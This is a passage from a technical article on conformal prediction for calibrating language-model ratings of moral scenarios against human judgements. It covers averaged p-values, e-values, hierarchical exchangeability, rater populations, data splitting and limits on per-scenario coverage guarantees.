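Averaging p-values can break the guarantee. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and there are two p-values. In 20% of cases, the first is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.2, and the second is 0.2 minus the first. In the other 80%, both equal the same number, drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 1. Each p-value is at most 0.1 in exactly 10% of cases, as it should be. But their average is 0.1 in all of the first 20% of cases, so the set misses the true verdict twice as often as intended.

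It can't get any worse than that. For any valid p-value $p$, the quantity

$$\max\left(0,\; 2 - \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

averages at most $2\alpha$. Because this function is convex, its average over the $m$ p-values is at least 1 whenever the average p-value is $\alpha$ or less. By Markov's inequality, this happens with a probability of at most $2\alpha$. The guarantee is therefore $1-2\alpha$, or 80% where the researcher asked for 90%.

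In experiments, Monte Carlo conformal prediction still achieves coverage close to $1-\alpha$. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) reports the same result and describes the reason for it as an open problem.

A counting argument seems to settle it. Imagine that the new item also has $m$ labels, and that the target is one of them. Suppose the items are exchangeable with one another, and so are the labels within each item. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023), which proves a marginal coverage guarantee under this condition, calls it hierarchical exchangeability. The target's score is then equally likely to hold any rank among all $m(n+1)$ scores. The researcher can't see the new item's scores, but treating them as infinitely large only raises the threshold. The resulting threshold is the calibration score with rank

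$$\lceil (1-\alpha)\,m(n+1) \rceil$$

which is exactly the one that Stutz and colleagues use. Their method therefore guarantees $1-\alpha$ when the labels are drawn as they describe. The loss to $1-2\alpha$ comes from a proof that allows for p-values that offset each other, as in the example above.

### What e-values add, and what they cost

Gauthier and colleagues recovered the $1-\alpha$ guarantee by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1, such as the bettor's money in the fair game used earlier to build confidence sequences. Their e-value is the candidate verdict's score divided by the average score of all the items, including the new one. If the scores are exchangeable, the true verdict's score is no larger on average than the others, so the ratio averages 1.

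The average of several e-values is also an e-value, which isn't generally true of p-values. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too, however they depend on each other. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the averaged ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For 90% coverage ($\alpha = 0.1$), the method drops a verdict only if its score is at least ten times the average.

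That is a very cautious rule. Suppose 92% of people call each act wrong, and the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.92. The set {wrong} would cover a random person's verdict 92% of the time. Gauthier and colleagues scored each verdict as minus the logarithm of the model's probability for it. "Acceptable" then scores 2.53, about nine times the average score of 0.28, so the e-value method keeps both verdicts.

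Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on 857 small photographs that people had labelled in conflicting ways. With a target of 70%, the e-value sets covered about 90% of labels and were larger than the p-value sets, which covered about 70%. A researcher who wanted a proven guarantee of 70% from the $1-2\alpha$ result would have to set $\alpha$ to 0.15 and would then get about 85% coverage, so by that comparison the e-value method is only slightly more conservative. But if the counting argument holds, the comparison is unnecessary, and the ordinary threshold is the better choice for a survey of moral verdicts.

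Other repairs also have drawbacks. Stutz and colleagues describe a version that holds back part of the calibration set to measure how the averaged p-values behave, which leaves less data for calibration. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) uses the largest p-value instead of the average. This is the same as building a separate set from each round of labels and merging them. The merged set covers at least as often as any one of them, but it can be much larger.

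### Covering the share of people

With only two possible verdicts, a set that includes both verdicts rules nothing out. It may mean that people are divided, or that the model can't predict a verdict they all agree on. An interval for the share of people who call the act wrong can distinguish these cases. A range of 55% to 65% indicates that people are divided, while 5% to 95% indicates that the model's estimate of the share is very uncertain.

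Researchers already collect the data for such intervals. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) takes moral dilemmas that many people have judged and prompts a model once for every human judgement. It computes the absolute difference between the share of people who call the action acceptable and the share of the model's answers that do. That difference could serve as a nonconformity score. If the score's 90% threshold were 0.15 and 60% of a model's answers to a new dilemma were "acceptable", the interval for the human share would run from 45% to 75%.

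*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) extends the idea to the whole distribution of opinion when there are three or more possible verdicts. Its method returns a set of distributions that contains the true one with a stated probability. A large set indicates that the model predicts opinion poorly, and a set near an even split indicates that people disagree. Stutz and colleagues had chosen not to calibrate on the distributions directly because they found the results hard to interpret. This objection is weak when there are only two verdicts, because the result is just a range of percentages.

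What an interval covers depends partly on the number of raters. If 60% of a population calls an act wrong, the share in a random panel of ten typically differs from 60% by about 15 percentage points. Javanmardi and colleagues point out that the available distributions of judgements are noisy versions of the true ones. If an interval is calibrated on panels of ten, its guarantee applies to the share in another panel of ten, which can differ from the share in the population.

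The closest conformal work to moral judgement concerns toxic comments and hate speech. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained a small text classifier on comments that at least ten people had labelled. It predicts the majority label and also a disagreement score,

$$d = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

where $a$ is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 for an even split and 0.8 for a 60/40 split. A comment goes to a human moderator if its prediction set contains both labels, or if the conformal interval for $d$ goes above a limit that the moderator chooses.

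With a 90% target, the sets covered the majority label in about 90% of the 38,855 test comments. But whether a set contained both labels correlated at only 0.24 to 0.28 with how much people disagreed. A two-label set calibrated on majority votes is therefore weak evidence that people are divided, which supports Villate-Castillo and colleagues' decision to predict disagreement separately. Their coverage guarantee also applies only to comments like the ones they kept, and requiring ten raters raised the share of toxic comments from 8% to 39%.

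A language model's own probabilities may be no better at revealing disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) found that the open model Qwen3-14B put nearly all its probability on one score when predicting review scores. The study used Monte Carlo conformal prediction where its data had several human labels per item.

### Whose ratings enter the calibration set

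All these guarantees apply to people like those who rated the calibration items. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that the same annotators label the calibration items and the new one. In a moral survey, the annotators might be online workers in one country, while the researcher wants to draw conclusions about a chatbot's users around the world.

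Recruiting a mixed group of raters does not solve this by itself, because coverage can differ between groups of raters just as it can between easy and difficult scenarios. If 80% of the raters come from one country and 20% from another, marginal coverage of 90% could mean 97.5% coverage for the larger group and 60% for the smaller.

For a population that supplied no ratings, the coverage guarantee depends on how closely its judgements match those of the population that did. When there are two possible verdicts, coverage of a given scenario can differ between the populations by at most the difference in the share who call the act wrong. If those shares differ by 15 percentage points on average, 90% coverage for one population implies at least 75% for the other. The researcher needs some ratings from the population that supplied none to estimate this difference, and it may be simpler to calibrate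 on them.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues looked for such differences between groups in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026). They computed nonconformity scores for four small open models against individual raters in four datasets of offensive, hateful or violent messages. In the one dataset with balanced demographics, they then measured how closely each model's profile of scores resembled each rater's. By chance, 25% of any group would be among the quarter of raters closest to a model. When they built the models' profiles from the other three datasets, the share was 21% to 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 28% to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

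Lai and colleagues call this pattern robust and suspect a shared bias in the models' training data, but the evidence is mixed. When they built the profiles from the same dataset as the raters, the figure for the sub-Saharan men ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model. The study used conformal scores only to compare people and models, so it doesn't report coverage for any group. Its results are a reason to check coverage by group, but they don't reliably show which groups will have lower coverage.

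No statistical rule determines the right population. A company that wants to predict complaints should sample its users, and a study of professional ethics might sample doctors or judges. But researchers can name the population in the guarantee, as in "90% of verdicts by adult residents of Brazil", instead of writing "90% of human judgements".

### Agreement and correctness

In the skin study, the dermatologists' opinions were evidence of which disease the patient had. People disagree about whether moral ratings are also evidence of something beyond the raters' opinions.

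One argument for treating people's moral ratings as evidence is that there is no independent test for wrongness, and most moral arguments appeal to someone's considered judgement at some point. Another is that many people together can be more reliable than one. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that when independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Some philosophers go further and hold that an act is wrong if people would condemn it under ideal conditions, which would tie careful ratings directly to moral truth. Caprio and colleagues similarly assume, for labels in general, that the true distribution is the one infinitely many "faithful" annotators would produce.

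The objection is that Condorcet's result also works in reverse. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. The votes, and the coverage of any conformal set built from them, would look the same as if the majority were right. The result also assumes that voters are independent, and raters who share an upbringing are not. Large majorities have approved of practices, such as slavery, that most people now condemn.

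A model can also match people's verdicts without matching their reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of ethical labels, but the moral grounds they gave differed from the annotators'.

The objection is the stronger argument about coverage itself. Good coverage is evidence about right and wrong only if there is a separate reason to trust the raters. We may have such a reason for some questions, such as whether to run down a pedestrian, but not for others. For the scenario that divides people 60/40, a set with both verdicts correctly describes what a randomly chosen person might say. It doesn't follow that both verdicts are morally defensible, or that the majority is more likely to be right.

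## When are repeated answers exchangeable across prompts?

Suppose a researcher records 1,000 errors, each the difference between a model's rating and a person's. If the errors come from 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from a population, their conformal threshold holds for the next scenario drawn from that population. If they all come from people rating one scenario, the same calculation gives a threshold that bounds the error for another person's rating of that scenario but provides almost no information about other scenarios.

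Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. To check this, we need to know how the researcher collected the answers and what the new case will be.

### Answers that can change places

Repeated answers to one prompt, each in a new conversation, are exchangeable because they are independent and come from the same distribution. If a model rates an act 20 times this way, the 20th rating has at least a 90% chance of falling within the range of the first 19, because it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being lower than all of them and at most a 1 in 20 chance of being higher.

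Scores can remain exchangeable even when prompts include a lot of other text. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) considers prompts that contain worked examples. If the examples come from a pool separate from the calibration and test cases, each score depends only on its own case, and the scores remain exchangeable. This holds even when a program picks different examples for each case, as long as the pool and the selection rule stay the same.

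An answer to one scenario usually isn't exchangeable with repeated answers to another, because the verdict probability tends to differ between scenarios. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) restates Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a distribution at random and then drew every observation independently from it. Repeated answers to a single randomly chosen scenario fit this description, because the scenario fixes the verdict probability and the answers then follow independently.

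If the researcher instead draws many scenarios at random and collects one answer to each, the answers are exchangeable. This holds even though some scenarios will be much harder than others, because a hard scenario is equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence.

A researcher can also collect several answers to each scenario and reduce them to one score. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) asks a model the same question several times, ranks the distinct answers by frequency, and records the rank of the first acceptable one. In a moral survey, the score could be the rank of a person's verdict among the model's verdicts. Each question contributes one number, so only the questions need to be exchangeable. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does the same with groups of answers sampled during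 training, and recomputes the threshold as the model changes.

### Several answers to each scenario

Keeping all the answers as separate observations breaks ordinary exchangeability. Suppose a model always refuses in half of all scenarios and always assists in the other half. A researcher draws two scenarios and collects two answers to each. The sequence "refuse, refuse, assist, assist" has probability 1/4, but "refuse, assist, refuse, assist" is impossible, because the first two answers come from the same scenario and must match.

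The researcher can still safely swap the two scenarios along with their answers, or swap the answers within a scenario. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses this fact in a proof: if the prompts are exchangeable and the answers to each prompt are independent draws from the same model, the groups formed by each prompt and its answers are also exchangeable.

If every scenario's first answer comes from an A/B question and its second from a yes/no question, the answers within a scenario aren't exchangeable. Shuffling the order of the wordings separately for each scenario solves this. The coverage guarantee then applies to a new scenario in a wording picked at random from the same list. Because this coverage is an average over the wordings, a researcher who cares about one wording should calibrate on answers to that wording alone.

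None of this applies to a seventh wording. In Liu's example, "Rate the overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5" and "How good is this response?" might get scores of 3 and 4 for the same text. Even if the six wordings were drawn at random from a larger population, they could support at most 86% coverage for a new one, because the new wording can have up to a 1 in 7 chance of producing larger errors than any of the six. Drawing a new wording independently for each scenario avoids this problem.

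### Answers that depend on earlier ones

Successive answers in one conversation are generally not exchangeable. Suppose a model's first answer is equally likely to be "refuse" or "assist", and each later answer repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. The sequence "refuse, refuse, assist" then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, while the same answers in the order "refuse, assist, refuse" have probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The same problem can arise when a researcher lists 20 scenarios in one message and asks for 20 ratings, since the model generates each rating with the earlier ones in its context.

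Whole conversations can still be exchangeable with each other. If a researcher holds 100 separate conversations, each about five newly drawn scenarios, the errors on the fifth answers give a valid threshold for the fifth answer in the next conversation, but that threshold may not be valid for a first answer.

Researchers also create dependence when they use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. A researcher ranking many outcomes by a model's preferences can save money by asking only about pairs that still look close, but this makes the later pairs harder than the earlier ones. If the model disagrees with people on 5% of the early pairs and 40% of the late ones, an error bound from the early pairs will be far too low for the late ones.

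Removing cases after seeing the results has a similar effect. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns against filtering the calibration set by whether the model was correct. Suppose a model disagrees with people on 30% of pairs and the researcher drops those pairs as noise. The remaining pairs show perfect agreement, so every prediction set will contain only the model's choice, and the sets will cover 70% of people's choices instead of 90%. A fixed filter that uses only the model's answers is safe if the researcher applies it to new cases too. For example, a study could exclude every scenario the model refuses to answer, and its guarantee would then apply to scenarios the model answers.

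Pairs can be dependent even when they are chosen in advance. Gupta and Kumar compared all 28 pairs among the eight summaries of each article, so every summary appeared in seven pairs. If an odd feature of one summary misleads the judge, all seven of its comparisons may be wrong. The exchangeable unit is therefore the article rather than the pair.

### Scenarios written by hand

When a philosopher writes 100 dilemmas, there is no random draw to justify treating them as exchangeable with the questions that people bring to a chatbot. The order of the list may also matter, since writers often begin with simple cases and move on to elaborate ones.

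As with averages, a random draw from the list supports claims only about that list. If we randomly pick 80 of the 100 dilemmas for calibration, a threshold from those 80 is valid for the other 20, regardless of the writer's habits. The guarantee extends to other dilemmas by the same writer only if we assume the writer would keep producing similar ones. To extend it to users' questions, we need to calibrate on users' questions.

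*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) acknowledges that its bounds "may become less tight" when the topic shifts or someone reformulates the prompt. This understates the problem, because without exchangeability a bound may be wrong rather than just loose.

### Splitting by row or by scenario

Most tests of conformal methods randomly split the rows of a finished table of ratings into a calibration half and a test half. A random split makes the rows of any fixed table exchangeable, however closely related they are. Coverage on the test half is therefore valid on average over splits, but only for rows of that table.

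Suppose a dataset has 200 ratings for each of five scenarios, and the model's error is the same for every rating of a given scenario. A random half of the ratings, used to set the 90% threshold, will almost certainly include about 100 from each scenario. The threshold is then the largest of the five errors, and it covers every rating in the test half. A sixth scenario drawn from the same population has a 1 in 6 chance of a larger error than any of the five, so coverage for new scenarios is only 83%. The test can't detect this because it contains no new scenarios.

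SummEval, the set of rated summaries used in several of the studies above, has the same structure. Fabbri and Kryściński (2020), in *SummEval*, built it to compare systems that summarise news articles, so its 1,600 rated summaries include 16 for each of only 100 articles. If a researcher puts a random half of the summaries in the calibration set, then for each test summary, that set will contain on average about 7.5 of the 15 other summaries of the same article. The chance that it contains none of them is about 1 in 35,000.

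Sheng and colleagues assumed that individual samples are exchangeable. If they randomly split SummEval by row rather than by article, coverage near 90% is good evidence about coverage on other summaries of the same 100 articles, but weaker evidence about coverage on summaries of new articles.

The difference can be very large for methods that learn from human ratings. For example, a judge's error might have two normally distributed parts: a shift shared by all summaries of an article, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a separate error for each summary, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A method that learned each article's shift from the calibration half could cover 90% of ratings in the test half with intervals of ±0.33. The same intervals would cover about 25% of ratings on new articles, whose shifts it had not learned. The methods that Sheng and colleagues tested use only the judge's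 outputs for the possible ratings, which probably aren't enough to identify an article. A method that also received the text might identify it easily.

To test coverage on new scenarios, the researcher should keep all the rows for a scenario on the same side of the split. For SummEval, that leaves 50 articles for calibration and 50 for testing. Splitting by row is right for filling in the rest of the table, for instance when people have rated half the summaries and a model will rate the others.

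### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Splitting by scenario makes the test fair, but the researcher still has to compute a valid threshold from grouped data. Yonghoon Lee, Rina Foygel Barber and Rebecca Willett developed a method for this in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. Their example is predicting the test score of a child in a new classroom, using data from a sample of classrooms in a city and several children in each.

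The method requires hierarchical exchangeability. Let $\tilde{Z}_k = (Z_{k,1}, \ldots, Z_{k,N_k})$ be the group of $N_k$ observations for scenario $k$, and let scenario $K+1$ be the new one. The data are hierarchically exchangeable if two kinds of reordering leave their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(\tilde{Z}_1, \ldots, \tilde{Z}_{K+1}) \stackrel{d}{=} (\tilde{Z}_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, \tilde{Z}_{\sigma(K+1)})$$

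for every reordering $\sigma$ of the groups, and, given the size of a group, every reordering of the observations inside it. The symbol $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". Scenarios drawn at random, with independent answers to each, meet both conditions.

Each calibration scenario gets the same total weight, $1/(K+1)$, which its answers share equally. The new scenario also has a weight of $1/(K+1)$, but because the researcher doesn't know its errors, the method treats them as infinitely large. The threshold is the smallest value at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$:

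$$T = \min\left\{t : \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\mathbf{1}\{s_{k,i} \le t\} \ge 1-\alpha\right\}$$

Here $s_{k,i}$ is the nonconformity score of answer $i$ to scenario $k$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The prediction set for a new answer contains every outcome whose score is at most $T$. If each scenario has one answer, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

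Suppose 18 scenarios have two ratings each, a nineteenth has 100, and the model's errors on the nineteenth are all smaller than its errors on the others. If the researcher pools the 136 ratings, the nineteenth scenario supplies 74% of them, and the ordinary 90% threshold is the 124th smallest error. That is only the 24th smallest of the 36 errors in the other scenarios, so the threshold covers just two thirds of them. The hierarchical method gives every scenario a weight of 1/20, so the threshold is the third-largest of those 36 errors.

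The proof is a weighted version of the counting argument for items with several human labels. If the researcher knew the errors for all $K+1$ scenarios, the threshold would be the smallest value $q$ at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. Reordering the scenarios or the answers inside them doesn't change $q$, so the new answer's error is at most $q$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. Because the method treats the new scenario's errors as infinitely large, $T$ can't be smaller than $q$. If no two scenarios have tied scores, coverage also has an upper limit:

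$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{the set contains the new outcome}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{2}{K+1}$$

Neither bound depends on the number of answers. For a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 92% with 99 calibration scenarios. With 19 or fewer scenarios, the upper bound is at least 100%, so it doesn't restrict coverage.

Having too few scenarios can also make the method useless. The $K$ calibration scenarios have a total weight of $K/(K+1)$, and the threshold is finite only if this is at least $1-\alpha$. A 90% interval therefore needs at least nine scenarios, and a 95% interval needs at least 19. With eight scenarios, the total weight is 8/9, or 88.9%, so the threshold for a 90% interval is infinite and the interval covers the whole scale, no matter how many answers each scenario has.

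With nine scenarios, the 90% threshold is the largest error among all the answers, so collecting more answers to those scenarios can raise it but not lower it. Ten scenarios are not much better, because the threshold is then the 99th percentile of the weighted errors. With 100 scenarios, it is the 90.9th percentile.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations comparing the method with three proposed by Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas. They targeted 80% coverage and used half of the groups to fit a prediction rule and the other half for calibration. Each entry gives average coverage and interval width over 500 trials.

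| Method | 10 calibration groups of 2 | 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5%, width 5.42 | 81.3%, width 3.84 |
| Equal weights, no allowance for the new group | 76.6%, width 4.36 | 79.5%, width 3.69 |
| One random observation from each group | 81.8%, width 4.82 | 80.5%, width 3.85 |
| A threshold for each group, then one across groups | 89.4%, width 5.75 | 96.3%, width 6.34 |

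Picking one observation from each group is valid and simple, but it discards data, so its coverage varies more between trials. The published standard errors imply that, with 50 groups of five, the standard deviation of coverage was about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for the hierarchical method. Leaving out the allowance for the new group lowers coverage by at most $(1-\alpha)/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of groups. For a 90% target, the loss is below one percentage point with 100 groups but can reach 15 with five.

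Dunn and colleagues' fourth method repeatedly picks one observation per group and averages the resulting p-values. They proved only $1-2\alpha$ coverage for it, but Lee and colleagues later showed that it is a form of hierarchical conformal prediction and therefore guarantees $1-\alpha$ coverage. Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which draws several human labels for each item, averages p-values in the same way, so the proof by Lee and colleagues supports the counting argument for its $1-\alpha$ guarantee.

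The guarantee remains an average over scenarios, although repeated answers also make it possible to limit how unevenly the errors fall.

### Using answers already seen from the new scenario

Hierarchical conformal prediction does not use answers to the new scenario itself. If, say, five people have already rated the scenario and the researcher wants to predict the sixth rating, the method ignores useful information, because the five ratings may show that the model is much too harsh on this scenario.

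The researcher can't simply add the five errors to the calibration set as another group. The proof assumes that the new scenario is a group like the others, including in how many answers it has. If the calibration scenarios have about 21 ratings each and the new one has five because the researcher chose to stop there, its size distinguishes it from the others, so it is no longer exchangeable with them.

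*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the new scenario's planned number of ratings arose in the same way as the other scenarios' totals, the researcher can give the ratings already seen their usual weights and treat only the missing ones as infinite. Suppose there are eight calibration scenarios, normally too few for a finite 90% interval, with 21 ratings each, and the researcher plans to collect 21 ratings for the new scenario too. Once three have arrived, the 18 missing ratings have a total weight of 18/(9 × 21), or 9.5%. This is below 10%, so the threshold is finite.

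Often there is no planned total number of answers for a new scenario. Let $o$ be the number already seen. In the method that Mallick and colleagues published in August 2026, the researcher picks a random "donor" from the calibration scenarios that have more than $o$ answers, assigns the donor's total $N$ to the new scenario, and removes the donor from the calibration set. The new scenario's total then arises in the same way as the other scenarios' totals.

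The first half of the $o$ answers, rounded down, serves to estimate the scenario's own average, which the method combines with a general prediction rule. To keep the groups comparable, it does the same with the first $\lfloor o/2 \rfloor$ answers to every calibration scenario. The remaining answers supply the scores. If $M$ scenarios were eligible to be the donor, the weight on infinity is

$$\frac{N-o}{M\,(N-\lfloor o/2 \rfloor)}$$

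which shrinks as more answers arrive. Coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$.

Mallick and colleagues tested the new method on simulated data with 20 groups of 21 observations, using ten groups to fit the prediction rule and ten for calibration. Ten calibration groups are too few for a 95% target, so the original hierarchical method always returned infinite intervals. The new method returned finite intervals once it had at least 14 observations from the new group. With 15 observations, coverage was 98% and the average width was 21.3. With 20, coverage was 95% and the average width was 15.8.

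With a 90% target, both methods gave finite intervals. The original method's intervals had an average width of 33.5 and coverage of 93%. The table gives the averages for the new method over 1,000 repetitions. The last column shows the width when the new group's observations serve only for calibration and not to estimate the group's average.

| Observations already seen | Coverage | Width | Width without the group average |
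|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 92.5% | 27.5 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 91.8% | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| 15 | 91.0% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 20 | 89.3% | 13.6 | 26.7 |

The final coverage was 89.3%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, which is consistent with the guarantee. Twenty observations made the intervals 60% narrower, and most of the narrowing came from estimating the group's average.

These simulations suit the method well, because the researchers gave each group a large random shift that only observations from that group could reveal. In a second set of simulations, they removed the shift and used the best possible general prediction rule. With five observations from a group, a version that put most of its weight on the group's average, estimated from just two of the five, had wider intervals than it did with no observations (5.7 compared with 5.0). For moral ratings, the benefit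 would depend on how much a model's errors on a scenario have in common. A few ratings will help a lot if a model is too harsh on assisted dying by about the same amount whoever the rater is, but much less if most of the error comes from disagreement between raters.

The method also worked on real data from the American Community Survey, in predicting the incomes of foreign-born workers in areas of California. With a 90% coverage target and 20 other areas as reference groups, the original hierarchical method gave intervals about $531,000 wide, with 98% coverage. Adding the incomes of 20 people from the new area reduced the width to about $175,000, with 94% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction using only those 20 people gave intervals that averaged about $211,000 wide.

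Unlike the original method, the new one assumes that a group's size is unrelated to the values of its observations. A moral survey would violate this assumption if the researchers collected extra ratings for the most contested scenarios. Mallick and colleagues simulated violations in which larger groups had systematically higher or lower outcomes. The lowest coverage was 89.1%, even with a correlation of 0.75 between a group's size and the shift in its outcomes, but the proof no longer applies in such cases. Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding how many ratings to collect for each scenario before seeing any ratings, and without regard to how contested the scenario looks.

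## Can a guarantee hold for each scenario and not only on average?

Marginal coverage of 90% can hide a serious failure on some kinds of scenario. If 80% of scenarios are easy and 20% are contested, intervals that contain the human rating for every easy scenario but only half of the contested ones still have 90% marginal coverage.

Split conformal prediction can easily produce such intervals because it uses the same threshold for every scenario. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model's errors might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 for easy scenarios and from 0 to 4 for contested ones. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% threshold is then 2, so every interval is ±2. But 90% coverage requires ±0.9 for the easy scenarios and ±3.6 for the contested ones.

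A researcher would prefer 90% conditional coverage for every scenario $x$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If scenarios never repeat, no distribution-free method can guarantee coverage for each scenario and still give useful intervals. The calibration set contains no ratings of the new scenario, and people might rate it quite differently from all the others. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no interval of finite length is enough. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) reviews this result. On a scale with fixed ends, the same reasoning means that the intervals must cover at least 90% of the scale on average.

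### One answer per scenario

Barber studied a weaker guarantee for yes-or-no answers. A researcher draws $n$ scenarios at random, collects one answer to each, and wants an interval for a new scenario's verdict probability, $\pi(X_{n+1})$. The interval has to be right only on average over new scenarios, but for every possible distribution of scenarios and answers:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\pi(X_{n+1}) \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

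Barber proved that if scenarios never repeat, any interval with this property must also contain the new scenario's answer, coded as 1 for "wrong" and 0 for anything else, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A narrow interval around 0.5 contains neither 0 nor 1, so it never contains the answer.

One imaginary model says "wrong" with probability one half in every scenario. Another always gives the same verdict on a given scenario, but someone chose each verdict in advance by tossing a coin. If the researcher asks about each scenario once, both models' answers look like coin tosses, and no analysis can tell the models apart. If "wrong" is coded as 1 and the other verdict as 0, the second model's probability of saying "wrong" equals its answer, so a valid 90% interval for that probability contains the answer 90% of the time. The first model produces the same data, so its intervals must also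 contain its answers 90% of the time.

We could tell the two models apart only if a scenario came up twice. In Barber's proof, the second model draws its scenarios from a finite list of $M$ distinct ones, and the chance of any repeat in $n$ answers is at most $n^2/M$. With 1,000 answers and a list of a billion scenarios, that bound is one in a thousand. We can make the chance negligible by making the list long enough.

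The same argument gives a minimum for the interval's average length. The second model's verdict probabilities can be any values from 0 to 1 that average one half. If they are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the interval has to contain such a draw 90% of the time, so its average length must be at least 0.9. This minimum also applies to the first model, because its data look the same.

More generally, for a model whose verdict probability is $t$ in every scenario, with $t$ at most one half, the average length is at least

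$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2t} \;\text{ if } \alpha < t, \qquad \frac{t}{2\alpha} \;\text{ if } t \le \alpha < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For 90% coverage, the minimum interval length is 0.75 when the verdict probability is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.05 when it is 0.01. Short intervals are therefore possible only for a model whose answers are nearly always predictable.

The sample size does not appear in the formula. If the researcher asks the first model about a million different scenarios, Hoeffding's formula gives the average verdict probability over all scenarios to within ±0.0014, but the interval for one new scenario must still have an average length of at least 0.9. Barber also constructed a procedure that comes close to the minimum length in large samples when the verdict probabilities are easy to estimate. For this model, it essentially returns the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and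 an empty set the tenth time, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

The same limit applies to the share of people who would call an act wrong, if only one person rates each scenario. Assuming that similar scenarios have similar verdict probabilities gives shorter intervals, but they are no longer distribution-free and may be wrong if a small change to a scenario can reverse the verdict.

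### What repeated scenarios add

Some surveys draw scenarios from a limited list, so the same one may come up more than once. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) works out how much repetition is enough for a guarantee to hold for each scenario. It measures variety by the effective support size, $M$, the smallest number of scenarios that together account for almost all of the probability. For 10,000 equally likely scenarios, $M$ is nearly 10,000. If a few hundred scenarios make up almost everything people ask, $M$ is a few hundred, however many rare scenarios there are.

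Lee and Barber proved that distribution-free intervals can become arbitrarily short only if $M$ is much smaller than $n^2$. The square comes from counting pairs, as in the birthday problem. A sample of $n$ answers contains about $n^2/2$ pairs, and if $M$ scenarios are equally likely, each pair has a 1 in $M$ chance of being about the same scenario. With 1,000 answers, we can expect about 50 matching pairs if there are 10,000 scenarios, but an average of only about 0.5 if there are a million.

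When $M$ is small enough, the shortest possible length is proportional to

$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}$$

so halving it takes four times as many answers. Knowing exactly how often each scenario comes up doesn't improve this rate, because the difficulty lies in how the verdicts vary between scenarios.

Surprisingly, $M$ can be much larger than $n$, in which case the researcher has probably never asked about the new scenario. Repeated scenarios still help because they show how good the researcher's guesses are. Let $\mu$ be a guess at a scenario's verdict probability $\pi$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two independent answers to that scenario. On average,

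$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-\mu)(y_2-\mu)\big] = (\pi-\mu)^2$$

which is the squared error of the guess. A single answer can't provide this. With a guess of 0.5, $(y_1-\mu)^2$ is always 0.25, whether the verdict probability is 0.5 or 1. With two answers, the product is 0.25 if they match and −0.25 if they differ. It averages zero for the model that answers at random and 0.25 for the model whose verdicts are fixed in advance.

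Lee and Barber combine these estimates over all the repeated scenarios and put a margin around the guess for the new scenario. If the average squared error is 0.01, Markov's inequality implies that at most 10% of scenarios have a squared error of 0.1 or more. The guess ±0.32 then covers the verdict probability in at least 90% of scenarios. The full method also allows for sampling error in the estimates. The coverage guarantee holds even if the guesses are bad, but the intervals are then wide. Lee and Barber leave a practical version of the method to future work.

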